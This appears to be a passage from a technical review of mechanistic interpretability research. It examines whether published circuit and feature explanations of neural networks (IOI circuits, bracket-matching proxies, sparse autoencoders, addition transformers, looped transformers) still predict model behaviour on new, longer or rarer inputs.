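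All the accounts agree that the answer to a and b is ab, so they predict the same result for every entry in the table. The dispute matters here because two accounts that both seemed complete left out much of the mechanism, even though the networks had one hidden layer, the mathematics was well understood, and the researchers could run every input. Researchers studying a language model have none of these advantages.

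### Four routes to error

An account that is exact on training inputs can be wrong on other inputs in at least four ways, and a complete account of the weights would prevent some of these errors better than others.

A component that is inactive on the training inputs can become active on others, as unit 2 does above x = 5. *Position* (2026), a paper on the unstated assumptions of interpretability research, points out that activation patching assumes the chosen components account for every causal pathway, and that Wang and colleagues did not state whether the IOI circuit does. Trained networks do keep leftover mechanisms, such as a rule about the first symbol in some bracket-checking classifiers. In principle, a complete account of the weights would prevent this kind of error, since it would include every component and the conditions that activate it. Finding the inputs that meet those conditions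 could still take a lot of work.

Simplifying an account can remove a detail that matters only outside the training inputs. The account "the network outputs x" also fails below zero, where it predicts −3 for f(−3) but the true value is 0. This error comes from replacing relu(x) with x, which makes no difference on the training inputs, and not from unit 2. Researchers have measured similar errors when they simplify larger models. A full list of the weights would avoid the error, but predicting an output from that list takes as much calculation as running the network. Any account short enough to be useful leaves something out, so it needs an error bound that covers the new inputs. Wu and colleagues obtained such a bound for the S5 table, but only for some networks.

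A component's role can also change off distribution. Suppose a unit computes relu(2x₁ − x₂) and its two inputs are always equal and positive in training. "Copies the input" then describes it exactly on the training inputs, but it outputs 5 on (3,1) and 0 on (1,3). Something similar could happen to the Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small. Their label describes what they do on IOI sentences, but where they attend depends on the outputs of earlier layers, which may be quite different in other text.

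Backup components make these changes harder to anticipate. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) explains that when several causes are each sufficient for an effect, methods that estimate what would happen without one of them can miss some causes entirely. A head that researchers dismissed for this reason could matter a lot on a new input where its counterpart fails. A complete account of the weights would prevent this error if it gave the calculation, 2x₁ − x₂, and not just the label.

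Interventions may cover too few cases. Patching usually moves activations between familiar inputs, so it tests only the combinations those inputs supply. In the equal-inputs puzzle, repeating the permitted interventions would never reveal that X2 is irrelevant. Patching can also mislead in the opposite way, by combining activations that never occur together and triggering a dormant pathway that the network does not use in ordinary runs. *Position* lists the absence of this effect as another assumption behind the method. A complete account of the weights would avoid the coverage problem without any intervention, because it would show a connection from X1 to X3 and none from X2.

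## Do published explanations hold when the inputs change?

Researchers test an explanation of a language model by choosing new inputs and checking whether the explanation still matches what the model does. Three groups ran such tests in 2024. Later studies examined how much an explanation depends on the data used to find it, and whether explanations built from learned features hold up better.

### Simplified versions of a network

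Researchers often explain an attention head by plotting a simplified version of the vectors it uses. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tests such simplifications by putting the simplified vectors back into the network and comparing the outputs of this proxy with those of the original network on familiar and new inputs.

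Their main task was bracket matching. After "{ [", the next closing bracket has to be "]", because "[" is the most recent bracket still open. Friedman and colleagues trained small transformers on 200,000 sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. The networks had two layers with one attention head each, and seemed to have learned a simple procedure:

1. The first layer works out how deeply nested each position is.
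2. The second layer uses the depth to attend to the most recent bracket that is still open, which determines the answer.

The networks reached perfect accuracy on sequences that kept a familiar pattern of opening and closing brackets but used different bracket types. They did almost as well on new patterns, but got only about 75% right on sequences nested more deeply than those in training.

The second-layer head scores each earlier position by multiplying a query vector from the current position with a key vector from the earlier one. Friedman and colleagues collected these vectors from 1,000 training sequences and built a simplified proxy of the model that kept only the directions in which the vectors varied most. With four directions, the proxy gave the same answers as the original model almost 100% of the time on familiar patterns. On new patterns, the original stayed nearly perfect while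 the proxy diverged from it considerably, so anyone who relied on the proxy would have predicted failures that did not happen.

Another simplification erred in the opposite direction, overestimating how well the network would generalize. The researchers made the head put all its attention on the highest-scoring position (one-hot attention), a change that doesn't depend on any dataset. The resulting proxy matched the original on familiar and new patterns but did slightly better than it at new depths.

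A proxy can perform worse or better than the network it simplifies, because simplification can remove information the network uses or information that interferes with it. Suppose each key holds two numbers, one spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the other from −0.5 to 0.5. The first accounts for 99.75% of the variance, so a method that keeps only the direction of greatest variance drops the second. This does no harm while the first number is enough to pick out the right bracket, but the proxy can't distinguish two brackets that differ only in the second. Friedman and colleagues think their proxies lost detail in a similar way. The simplified vectors still showed coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but not the finer distinctions the network used on harder inputs. Even with eight directions, the proxy did poorly at some depths just beyond the training range, such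 as 11 and 12, where the original succeeded.

Suppose that, in a deeply nested sequence, the head gives 40% of its attention to the correct bracket and splits the other 60% among several wrong ones. Although the correct bracket has the highest score, the combined signal from the others can still produce a wrong answer. The one-hot proxy removes that interference by moving all the attention to the top position, so it can answer correctly when the network doesn't. Its advantage did come largely from cases where the original attended most to the correct bracket.

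Friedman and colleagues then trained larger transformers to predict the next character in Java functions. They simplified one attention head at a time and measured how often the simplified model agreed with the original on characters the original predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. It was not clearly lower on more deeply nested Java, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues to which bracket comes next.

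The largest gaps appeared when the network had to repeat a word from earlier in the function. Simplifying one attention head cut agreement on such words to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on the unseen languages. This head seemed to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. Copying requires attention to one exact position, whereas many nearby characters can help predict a space or a keyword.

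Fitting the simplification to more varied data might narrow these gaps, but it could still drop features that are weak yet important. The networks were also small, and each test simplified only one component. Simplifying a whole circuit might produce larger errors.

### Searching for a circuit's worst inputs

A circuit can match its model on average over many prompts and still behave very differently on a few. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for such prompts for three published circuits. The first was the IOI circuit. The second, from a four-layer model, predicts the next argument name in a docstring, the documentation of a Python function. The third completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 41.

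For each task, they ran the circuit 1,000 times on each of 1,000 prompts, giving a million comparisons. In each run, they replaced the contributions from outside the circuit with those from a different prompt. They measured the difference between the circuit's and the model's next-token probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the two match and has no upper limit.

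| Circuit | Average divergence | 99th percentile | Largest found |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst IOI cases often involved romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggested that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but active in romantic ones, though they did not identify those parts. Their dataset contained only eight objects, so other objects could produce larger failures.

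Seven of the ten worst docstring cases shared the same replacement prompt, which contained an argument called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the word did not appear in the prompt it was completing. Components outside the circuit can therefore strongly affect the answer, though only with a mixture of activations that ordinary runs don't produce. The test was also harsher than earlier ones. For IOI, previous researchers changed only the names in the replacement prompt, while uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso let the object and place change too.

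The greater-than circuit held up better. Even in its ten worst cases, its top answer matched the model's. Those cases combined a late starting year, such as one ending in 94, with replacement activations from a year ending in 01. Only five two-digit numbers are greater than 94, while 98 are greater than 01, so the two sets of probabilities should differ most in such cases.

The researchers also calculated how many random prompts a test needs to limit the failures it could miss. With 1,049 independent prompts, the sample's 99.5th percentile is an upper bound on the true 99th percentile with 95% confidence. This guarantee applies only to prompts from the same distribution, and it doesn't cover the worst 1% of them.

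### IOI prompts that break the published algorithm

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the IOI circuit on passages that repeat both names. Wang and colleagues had tried such passages only on the full model. In one version, a sentence such as "Mary was happy" comes before John gives the drink. In another, Mary's name appears three times and John's twice.

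The three-step procedure has no name left to output in either version. If it removed only the name that occurs most often, it would choose John in the second version. A rule that removes the giver would choose Mary every time. The model followed none of these rules exactly. It still scored Mary above John, but the gap shrank with each added mention of her name. The table gives the average gap on 200 passages of each type.

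| Passage | Full model | Published circuit | Circuit found on these passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| Mary twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Mary three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

If the model has to choose between the two names, a gap of 3.48 gives Mary about a 97% chance, and gaps of 2.12 and 1.23 give about 89% and 77%. So the verbal algorithm predicted that the model would fail, the published circuit predicted that it would do almost as well as before, and its actual performance was in between.

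The circuit did too well because of how researchers isolate it. On the original prompts, only the second "John" had an important path to the heads that detect repetition, so the circuit includes that path and the test ablates similar paths from other words. On the new passages, the second "Mary" also sends a signal to these heads, but the test removes it. The circuit therefore detects only John's repetition and suppresses only John. One of the S-Inhibition heads attends roughly equally to the second mention of each name in the full model, but more than twice as much to John's in the isolated circuit.

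Nainani and colleagues then searched for circuits on the new passages. Both circuits contained all 26 heads and 110 connections of the original, plus 10 connections from the second "Mary" and, in the longer version, another 10 from the third. The original connections made up 92% of the connections in the shorter version's circuit and 85% in the longer version's. The researchers concluded that the original circuit generalized surprisingly well.

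That conclusion is reasonable for the components, since the same heads functioned in much the same way. It doesn't hold for predictions made with the original circuit, which lacked the few connections that reduced the model's preference for Mary. The new circuits corrected those predictions, but the researchers needed the new passages to find these circuits. Even with the new circuits, it was unclear how the model chooses between two repeated names. Both the model and the circuit did better when Mary's name came first, and Nainani and colleagues traced part of this effect to a head that favors whichever name appears first.

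### Circuits found from different data

Researchers now often find circuits with automated methods that estimate how much each connection affects the output, average the estimates over a set of prompts, and keep the most important connections. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard examined how much the resulting circuit depends on the prompts.

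The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections they share divided by the number found in either. For datasets made by drawing prompts at random from an existing one, with repeats allowed, the average overlap was 0.56. At that level, two circuits with 100 connections each would share about 72. The average was 0.79 for new prompts from the same generator and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. These averages cover three language models and up to three tasks.

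Part of this variation comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of each connection separately on each IOI prompt, without approximation. The standard deviation was often about half the average effect. A popular faster method increased the variation, with standard deviations often larger than the average. The researchers studied only one family of automated methods. They also treated every connection as equally important, so circuits that differ in less important connections could still share a stable core.

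Faithfulness scores don't always help in choosing between such circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits of the same size from the same method. In one set of comparisons, the circuit that behaved worse on held-out prompts scored better on a standard faithfulness measure in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method. For one of these methods, the figure rose from 24% to 46% when ablated activations were replaced with averages instead of activations from other prompts.

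Differences in wiring would matter less if the circuits still worked on each other's inputs. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this on four tasks and three models. They kept each task's rule the same while changing its wording, complexity or subject matter. IOI, for example, had versions with two or three people. They then measured the faithfulness of one version's circuit on another version. Both circuits worked on the other's version in 43 of 136 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

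Some of the failures were large. In one task, the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the object in a given box. A circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 on such questions (1 means it matches the full model) but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. By contrast, all nine pairs in a sequence-copying task worked in both directions.

Rai and colleagues also showed that a single circuit can combine two mechanisms and still score well. A circuit for addition scored −0.17 on the box task, and a circuit for the box task scored 0.12 on addition. But a single circuit found using a mix of both sets of prompts scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Most of its connections came from one or both of the original circuits. A circuit's high score on a varied dataset therefore doesn't show that the model handles every example in the same way.

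### Feature dictionaries on new text

Another approach describes activations in terms of features. A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, and describes each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers hope that each direction stands for a recognizable concept. A transcoder uses the same kind of sum to predict a perceptron layer's output from its input. Both learn from activations on a particular body of text, so they can miss directions that matter mainly on other text.

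Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this mismatch the faithfulness gap in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*. They compare the r directions in which activations are strongest on the new text with the dictionary's r main directions. If P and Q are the matrices that project activations onto the first and second sets of directions, the gap is ‖P − Q‖, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of P − Q. A gap of 0 means the two sets span the same space.

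In a simple example with two dimensions and r = 1, the average squared activation on the new text is 9 along its strongest direction and 1 along the perpendicular direction. A dictionary that keeps only the strongest direction loses 1 out of 10. If the dictionary's direction is off by 30 degrees, the squared gap is 2 sin²(30°) = 0.5, and the loss rises by (9 − 1)/2 × 0.5 = 2, to 3 out of 10. Lim and colleagues proved that, with more dimensions, the extra loss lies between two multiples of the squared gap if the strongest r directions are clearly stronger than the rest.

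The study used GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4B on web text from after the models' training period, financial filings, and prompts designed to make models hallucinate. Its remedy rotates the dictionary toward the strongest directions on the new text, then adjusts it to better fit the new activations. This uses about 2,000 activations and takes less than three seconds for these models.

The researchers tested whether a dictionary had identified features that mattered by removing its 32 highest-ranked features and measuring how far the model's score for its prediction fell. On the hallucination prompts, the normalized drop was 0.74 for GPT-2's original transcoder and 0.96 for the adapted one. For a sparse autoencoder on the larger model Llama-3.1-8B, adaptation increased the drop only from 0.789 to 0.794.

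Closing the gap does not by itself make an explanation more accurate. When Lim and colleagues rotated GPT-2's dictionary without the second adjustment, the gap fell from 7.63 to 0, but the score on the removal test fell from 0.74 to 0.44. The gap measures how much of the activation a dictionary can capture, but a strong direction may not affect the answer.

The adaptation can also change what a feature appears to do. For a prompt that GPT-2 completes with "American", the same three features were active with the same strengths before and after the adaptation, but their estimated contribution to nationality words, relative to other words, rose from −0.55 to 1.39. A researcher would therefore have to recheck old feature labels after adapting the dictionary. Because the method needs activations from the new text, researchers can use it to repair an explanation after the inputs change, but not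 to predict how the explanation will fail.

Researchers had earlier tested whether dictionary features make better classifiers on new data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared classifiers that used these features with logistic regression, a simple method applied directly to the activations. Logistic regression generally did better on the eight test sets, which changed the inputs by, for example, switching the language or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) found features in the model Gemma 2 that indicated whether a question was answerable across several kinds of data, but the standard search method did not select them. The difficulty in this case was knowing which features would generalize.

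Sparse autoencoders can fail on new combinations of concepts even when each concept appeared in training. In a toy example from *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), the training data contained concepts 1 and 2 together, and 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. Sparse autoencoders failed to reconstruct the missing combination, even with full supervision. Sparse coding, which searches for the best few features separately for each input, recovered all three concepts. However, this was a small problem in which the researchers knew the true features, an advantage nobody has with a language model.

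### The defense of the published accounts

Supporters of these explanations can reply that researchers proposed them only for narrow tasks. Nainani and colleagues themselves say there is no prior reason to expect a circuit to generalize beyond the prompts used to find it. On this view, a failure when Mary's name appears twice doesn't count against the IOI circuit as an explanation of the original task.

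This is a fair answer to the test with repeated names, and partly to the tests on unseen programming languages. But it doesn't explain failures on the original task. The romantic objects, for example, were already in the IOI dataset. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt and found that the circuits grouped by prompt format. When the recipient's name came after the giver's, the model marked it with a feature that the researchers described as "second item in a parallel pair". This feature helped separate the circuits for the two name orders, both of which appear in the original templates.

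The account also explains the model's correct answers much better than its errors. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices of GPT-2 small with those of its IOI circuits. The original circuit and three found by automated methods matched the model's choices on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but reproduced only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors (about 15% for the original circuit).

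A high overall score can hide a circuit's failure to reproduce the model's errors. In one of Zhang and colleagues' test sets, the model made 225 errors on 26,000 prompts, so a circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model more than 99% of the time without reproducing any of those errors. They extended the original circuit by restoring attention heads at particular positions, which raised the share of errors it reproduced from 14% to 75% and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points. The original circuit had left out much of what causes the model's mistakes, even on ordinary IOI prompts.

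Supporters can also point out that two circuits with different connections may carry out the same mechanism. The best evidence is in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026). They gave five Pythia models sequences like "A B C D … A B C", where the correct next token is D. The rule stayed the same, but the tokens came from four frequency bands, from rare to common in the models' training data. They found 75 circuits, counting those from a mixed condition and repeated searches.

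Circuits from different bands had somewhat different connections, and the differences looked systematic. To test whether they mattered, the researchers started with the connections common to all bands, then added those found in only one. The added connections helped 81% to 97% as much on other bands as on the band they came from. In the four larger models, the researchers also swapped activations between sequences from different bands. The output followed the swapped-in activation at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both sequences came from the same band.

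To check that their method could detect mechanisms that did differ, they also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorized table after another. Ablations confirmed that six of these networks used separate components for the two rules. In all six, connections found for only one rule did not help with the other. Repeating some of the main tests on subject–verb agreement again showed different connections with similar effects.

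These results justify caution about the low overlaps that Méloux and colleagues measured. They are harder to apply to the failures that Rai and colleagues found, because that study changed the form of the task, not just how common its tokens were. Its strongest evidence of different mechanisms is the seven pairs in which neither circuit worked on the other's version, four of them from IOI. The 86 one-way failures are more ambiguous, since Bayat Makou and colleagues also found uneven transfer between circuits that seemed to share a mechanism.

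That uneven transfer limits how much the defense helps with prediction. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on the two more common token-frequency bands averaged only 71.7% accuracy on the two rarer ones, while the full model was at least 92.9% accurate in every band. The mechanism appeared to be the same throughout, but a researcher using only the circuits from common tokens would have predicted far more errors on rare tokens than the model made.

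## Can a known algorithm predict failures on longer or rarer problems?

Arithmetic is a good place to test predictions made from a mechanism, because the correct answers are known and some problems are clearly harder than others. In 555 + 446, the units column gives 11, and the carried 1 then passes through two columns that each sum to 9, so the first digit of the answer, 1001, depends on the last digits of the two numbers. Long chains of carries like this are rare in random sums, and longer numbers allow longer chains.

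### A carry that travels too far

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, studied a one-layer transformer that adds two five-digit numbers. It writes the answer from left to right, so it has to produce the highest digit first and can't start from the units as people do. Quirke and Barez looked at which digits each of its three attention heads attends to, and ablated the heads one at a time. They concluded that the network computes a middle digit of the answer as follows:

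1. One head adds the two digits in that column and drops any ten, so that 7 + 8 gives 5.
2. Another head distinguishes three cases in the next column to the right: the column produces a carry, it sums to exactly 9, or neither.
3. The remaining head detects whether the column two places to the right produces a carry.
4. The perceptron layer combines these results. It adds 1 if the next column produces a carry, or if the next column sums to 9 and the one after that produces a carry.

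The evidence for these steps is uneven. On questions without carries, ablating the head in step 1 raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while ablating either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08. This fits the division of labor. But Quirke and Barez did not test their proposal that the perceptron layer stores an answer for each of the 60 possible combinations of results from the heads.

No step looks more than two columns to the right. The table applies the account to 555 + 446.

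| Answer digit | Sum in its own column | Next column to the right | Column after that | Digit from the account | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 0 | 9 | 9, so no carry | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 9 | 9 | 11, so a carry | 0 | 0 |
| Tens | 9 | 11, so a carry | none | 0 | 0 |
| Units | 11 | none | none | 1 | 1 |

The account gives 0001 because the carry is three columns away from the thousands digit and only two are visible. It gives the right answer to 45 + 55, where the carry passes through a single 9. The network's loss followed the same pattern, low for carries through one 9 and high for carries through more than one.

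The network's exact wrong answer is less certain. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) gives the one-layer network's answer as 0901, which is the result if each digit uses only the carry from the next column and ignores the case of a 9. If the network produced 0901, the 2023 account correctly predicts a failure on this question but gets the hundreds digit of the network's answer wrong.

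The account also implies a failure rate. In random five-digit sums, a failure requires a column that sums to 10 or more (a 45% chance), and the next two columns to its left must each sum to 9 (10% each). This pattern can occur in three positions, but only one at a time, so the rate should be 3 × 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1.35%. Quirke and colleagues trained a one-layer network of the same design, and it got 12,621 of a million test questions wrong, or 1.26%. The agreement may be partly luck, because the network uses a somewhat different method for the first two digits of the answer that Quirke and Barez had not worked out, and the test questions may have included extra carries.

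Quirke and Barez say in their introduction that their analysis predicted the failure and that experiments then confirmed it, but the rest of their paper supports a weaker claim. Before they examined the heads, they listed the subtasks that any method of addition needs. They expected the network to learn long carries last, because these are the rarest subtask and depend on the others. They then plotted the training loss separately for each kind of question and saw that it stayed high on long carries. Their account of the heads came later and explained the loss curves. Someone with only that account could have forecast the failure, as in the table, but that isn't how they discovered it. The training data also included long carries, and Quirke and Barez had deliberately added more of them.

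Attempts to fix the problem give better evidence that the account had found the cause. Quirke and colleagues report that adding even more long carries to the training data sped up training but did not lower the final loss, as it should have if the network had seen too few examples. Neither extra heads in the single layer nor an extra step before the answer helped. The smallest change that worked was adding a second layer, with three heads in each layer.

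### Many networks with one algorithm

Quirke and colleagues (revised 2026) trained 46 models on addition, subtraction or both. Each model handles numbers of one fixed length, from 5 to 15 digits. Nearly all have two or more layers, and 60% of their training questions came from a generator that favored hard cases. Twenty-nine of the models made fewer than ten errors on a million test questions, and 27 of those can add.

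In all 27, the researchers found the components needed for the same method of handling carries:

1. Give each column the value 1 if its digits sum to 10 or more, 0 if they sum to 8 or less, and U (uncertain) if they sum to 9.
2. To find the carry into a column, take the value of the column to its right. If that is U, take the next value to the right, and so on. The units column can't receive a carry, so its value is always 0 or 1 and settles any remaining doubt.
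3. Add the carry to the column's own sum and drop any ten.

For 555 + 446, the hundreds, tens and units columns have the values U, U and 1. The carry into the thousands column is therefore 1, and the answer is 1001. The method works for any number of consecutive columns that sum to 9. A Python implementation completed a million additions without an error.

The networks implemented this method differently. Different heads did the same subtask in different models, and some models also computed a simpler carry signal that they didn't need. Models for longer numbers had more backup components and finished computing carries later. The result appeared two tokens later than necessary in models for five or six digits, and three tokens later in a model for eight. As in the language models that Trott compared, a list of heads would not transfer from one network to another, but here a description of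 the algorithm would.

The evidence is strongest for four models, where the researchers patched activations and showed that changing only the deciding carry changed exactly the answer digits that depended on it. For the rest, they relied on an automated search with ablations. To test whether the components they had found were enough, they kept 48 of the 152 components in a five-digit model (counting a head or perceptron layer separately at each token position) and replaced the others with averages. The model retained 94% of its accuracy, but it retained none when they kept 48 random components instead. Under a harsher ablation, the chosen components retained 62%.

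The same check revealed missing components in models that both add and subtract. In a six-digit model, the chosen components retained only about half the accuracy on subtractions with a positive answer, and 37% on those with a negative answer. The search had missed a group of heads because they can compensate for one another. Restoring about ten heads raised the retained accuracy to at least 94%.

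This is reasonable evidence that an accurate adder of this kind will handle long carries. It doesn't show that a network containing the algorithm must be accurate, because the comparison included only accurate networks. The 14-digit addition model made 199 errors per million. Two 11-digit models with the same number of layers and heads made 0 and 11,066 errors per million on addition. The only major difference in their training was that the worse one started from the weights of a smaller adder.

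The 46 models also don't test length generalization, because each network is trained and tested on numbers of only one length. In the largest models, which handle 10 to 13 digits, the activations that represent "carry" and "no carry" lie closer together than in smaller models, which hints at some difficulty with longer numbers. Quirke and colleagues attribute this to the model fitting more digits into the same range, not to a change of algorithm.

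### Why a correct algorithm can stop working

The three-step method for carries applies to inputs of any length, but a network implements any method with approximate parts, and some of these depend on input length.

A model can fail on longer problems because of how it represents position. Many transformers add a learned vector to each token to mark its place in the input. If no training input reaches position 60, training never adjusts the vector for that position to the task. Longer problems can also change the distances between tokens. In a five-digit sum, two digits in the same column are always six tokens apart, but in a six-digit sum they are seven apart. An attention head that had learned to look back six tokens would then combine digits from different columns.

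A transformer without position vectors can still track position, for example by computing 1/t at position t. This value differs by about 0.011 between positions 9 and 10, but by only about 0.0001 between positions 99 and 100, so distinguishing adjacent positions requires larger weights as t grows.

Attention also spreads out as the input gets longer. Suppose a head gives the right token a score 5 points above every other token. When the scores are converted to shares of attention, the right token receives about 148 times as much as any other token. That is 93% of the attention among 12 tokens, 50% among 150, and 13% among 1,000. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, point out that if the weights are bounded and nothing compensates for length, the influence of any fixed number of nearby tokens approaches zero as the input grows. Theorists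 often compensate by multiplying the scores by the logarithm of the input's length.

Rounding can then change what a head does. With that multiplication, a token whose score is γ below the top one gets N^(−γ) times the top token's weight in an input of N tokens. If the computer rounds values of 2^(−p) or less to zero, the lower-scoring token gets no weight once N reaches 2^(p/γ), which is 256 tokens for p = 8 and γ = 1. From that length on, a head that blends many tokens on short inputs would average only the tokens tied for the top score.

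Finally, small errors accumulate over the steps. If a network gets each step right 95% of the time when all earlier steps were right, it completes 11 steps correctly 57% of the time and 29 steps 23% of the time. Dijkstra applied the same calculation to the parts of a program.

These problems may not appear at the lengths used in training, and a researcher could not predict them from knowing only that the head attends to the matching digit. A researcher who also knew the size of the score gap and how position enters the calculation could estimate the length at which the head will start to fail.

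### Right up to half the maximum length

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) constructs a family of networks that fail in this hidden way. Their task is to predict what followed earlier occurrences of the current token, as induction heads do. The usual solution takes two layers. In the first, each position copies the token just before it. In the second, the current position attends to positions whose copied token matches the current token.

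The faulty version has two heads in the first layer, and each does the copying correctly in only part of the input. For a maximum length of 100, the design works like this:

- Head A copies the token one place back at positions 1 to 75, but two places back after that.
- Head B copies the token two places back at positions 1 to 25, but one place back after that.
- The second layer uses the results of head A when the current position is below 75, and those of head B from 75 onward.

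The network is right on every input of up to 50 tokens, wherever the input starts in the window. An input that ends before position 75 lies entirely where head A is correct, and one that ends at 75 or later must start at 26 or later, where head B is correct. But when an input fills the whole window, the network switches to head B at position 75, and head B has copied the wrong tokens in the first 25 positions. The prediction then mixes in tokens that came two places after a match.

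No behavioral test on inputs of up to 50 tokens could reveal this fault. Unlike the dormant components described earlier, both heads are active on short inputs and make mistakes there too, but the second layer doesn't use the output of whichever head is wrong. A researcher who checked the first layer at every position would see the mistakes and could forecast the failure. A researcher who checked it only near the start of the window would miss the problem, because head A would explain everything they saw.

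Huang and colleagues also looked for this kind of position-dependent behavior in trained networks. In five small transformers that handled longer inputs well, and in GPT-2 small, position affected attention mostly through the distance between two tokens, not their location in the window. Even the most irregular head in the small networks attended mainly to the preceding token wherever the input started. So the faulty design shows that such failures are possible, but trained networks don't seem to learn it easily.

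Their main theorem gives conditions that rule out failure on longer inputs. The contribution of position must depend only on the distance between tokens, and a single idealized transformer must be able to do the task at every length while using position only in limited ways, such as "the previous token" or "every second token". The learner must fit every input up to half the maximum length and choose very nearly the simplest network that does so. If the maximum length is large enough, that network will also be right on inputs up to the full length. Because the theorem assumes a perfect fit and an idealized learner, it does not guarantee the same result for ordinary training.

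In practice, the theorem's condition predicts well which tasks transformers can generalize to longer inputs. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. They chose training settings by performance up to length 100, so lengths 101 to 150 are the fairer test. On 17 simple formal languages, transformers generalized to the longer strings for the 13 that meet the condition and failed on the other four.

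Copying shows why the use of position matters. If every token in a string is different, the network can find its place by content, as an induction head does. Transformers with position vectors correctly copied 98.6% of such strings at lengths of 101 to 150 tokens, compared with 4.4% for transformers without them, which have trouble picking out even the previous token in a long input. But when tokens repeat, content no longer identifies the place, and the network would have to match positions across a distance that grows with the string. The theorem covers neither copying arbitrary strings nor adding n-digit numbers, and the trained transformers did badly at copying longer arbitrary strings.

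These forecasts come from analyzing the task, without inspecting a particular network. They identify which tasks transformers of this type tend to fail on, but not the length at which a given network will fail or the answer it will give.

The theorem also leaves open how long the training inputs must be. Izzo and colleagues answered this for idealized one-layer transformers by comparing two of them, which could be the true function and the learned one. They proved that if the two agree to within ε on every input of up to N tokens, they agree to within a constant multiple of ε on inputs of any length, provided N is at least of the order of

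max( 2^(p/γ), L²Δ⁷|Σ|⁶τ² / ε² ).

Here p is the number of bits of precision, γ the smallest gap between attention scores, L a measure of the size of the weights, Δ the period of the position signal, |Σ| the number of possible tokens, and τ the distance over which a head can use relative position. The proof shows that for any long input there is a short one on which both transformers behave almost as they do on the long one, so if they disagreed on the long input, they would also have disagreed on the short one.

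The same reasoning could in principle apply to a network and a researcher's account of it, if both fit the definition. Agreement up to length N would then justify predictions at every length, a guarantee that such accounts usually lack. But the bound on N is discouragingly large. Doubling the number of possible tokens multiplies the second term by 64. With ten tokens, ε = 0.1 and every other quantity set to 1, that term is 100 million before any constant factor. The bound gives a sufficient length, and much shorter inputs may be enough in practice. Izzo and colleagues also proved a bound for two layers, which again grows with the size of the weights.

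### A mechanism that outlasts its training, for a while

A looped transformer passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly, so it can run more passes on a longer problem without new weights. It therefore seems the most likely kind of network to reuse a learned step indefinitely. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) examines two looped designs, each with three layers and no position vectors. In the main task, the input names a starting entity and a series of relations, and the network has to follow the relations in order through an artificial knowledge graph. Training inputs had at most 12 tokens (the entity and up to 11 relations), and the network received feedback only on its final answer.

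In one design, the number of passes matches the length of the input, and the network's mechanism looks like a simple program. A marker at the end of the input holds the current entity. On each pass, the marker attends to the next relation and replaces the entity with the one the relation leads to. On inputs of 15 tokens, the researchers could read the correct entity off the marker after every pass. They then replaced the marker's activations with those from another example. In 95.2% of cases, the network applied the original input's 14th relation to the other example's entity, although training inputs never had more than 11 relations.

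The network also has to keep track of which relations it has used. Liang and colleagues compared the activations at each relation when its turn came with those at the same relation two passes later. The average difference gave them a direction that separates "ready" from "used". They tested it on the 14th relation in inputs of 20 tokens:

| Activations at the 14th relation | Correct entity after that step |
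|---|---|
| Left alone | 93.8% |
| Replaced with the "used" version | 9.4% |
| "Used" version plus the "ready" direction | 93.8% |
| "Used" version plus a random direction of the same size | 9.4% |

The researchers caused the drop to 9.4% themselves, with a replacement that made the network skip a relation. The intervention that brought accuracy back to 93.8% therefore reversed their disruption rather than repairing a natural failure. It is still good evidence about the mechanism, because the researchers had measured the direction only on relations 5 to 11 and it worked just as well on the 14th. The network was therefore using the same signal beyond its training length.

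Someone who knew this mechanism from 12-token inputs would have predicted that the network would also work on longer ones. It still got 70.3% of final answers right at 20 tokens, down from 100% at 12, but only 1.6% at 30.

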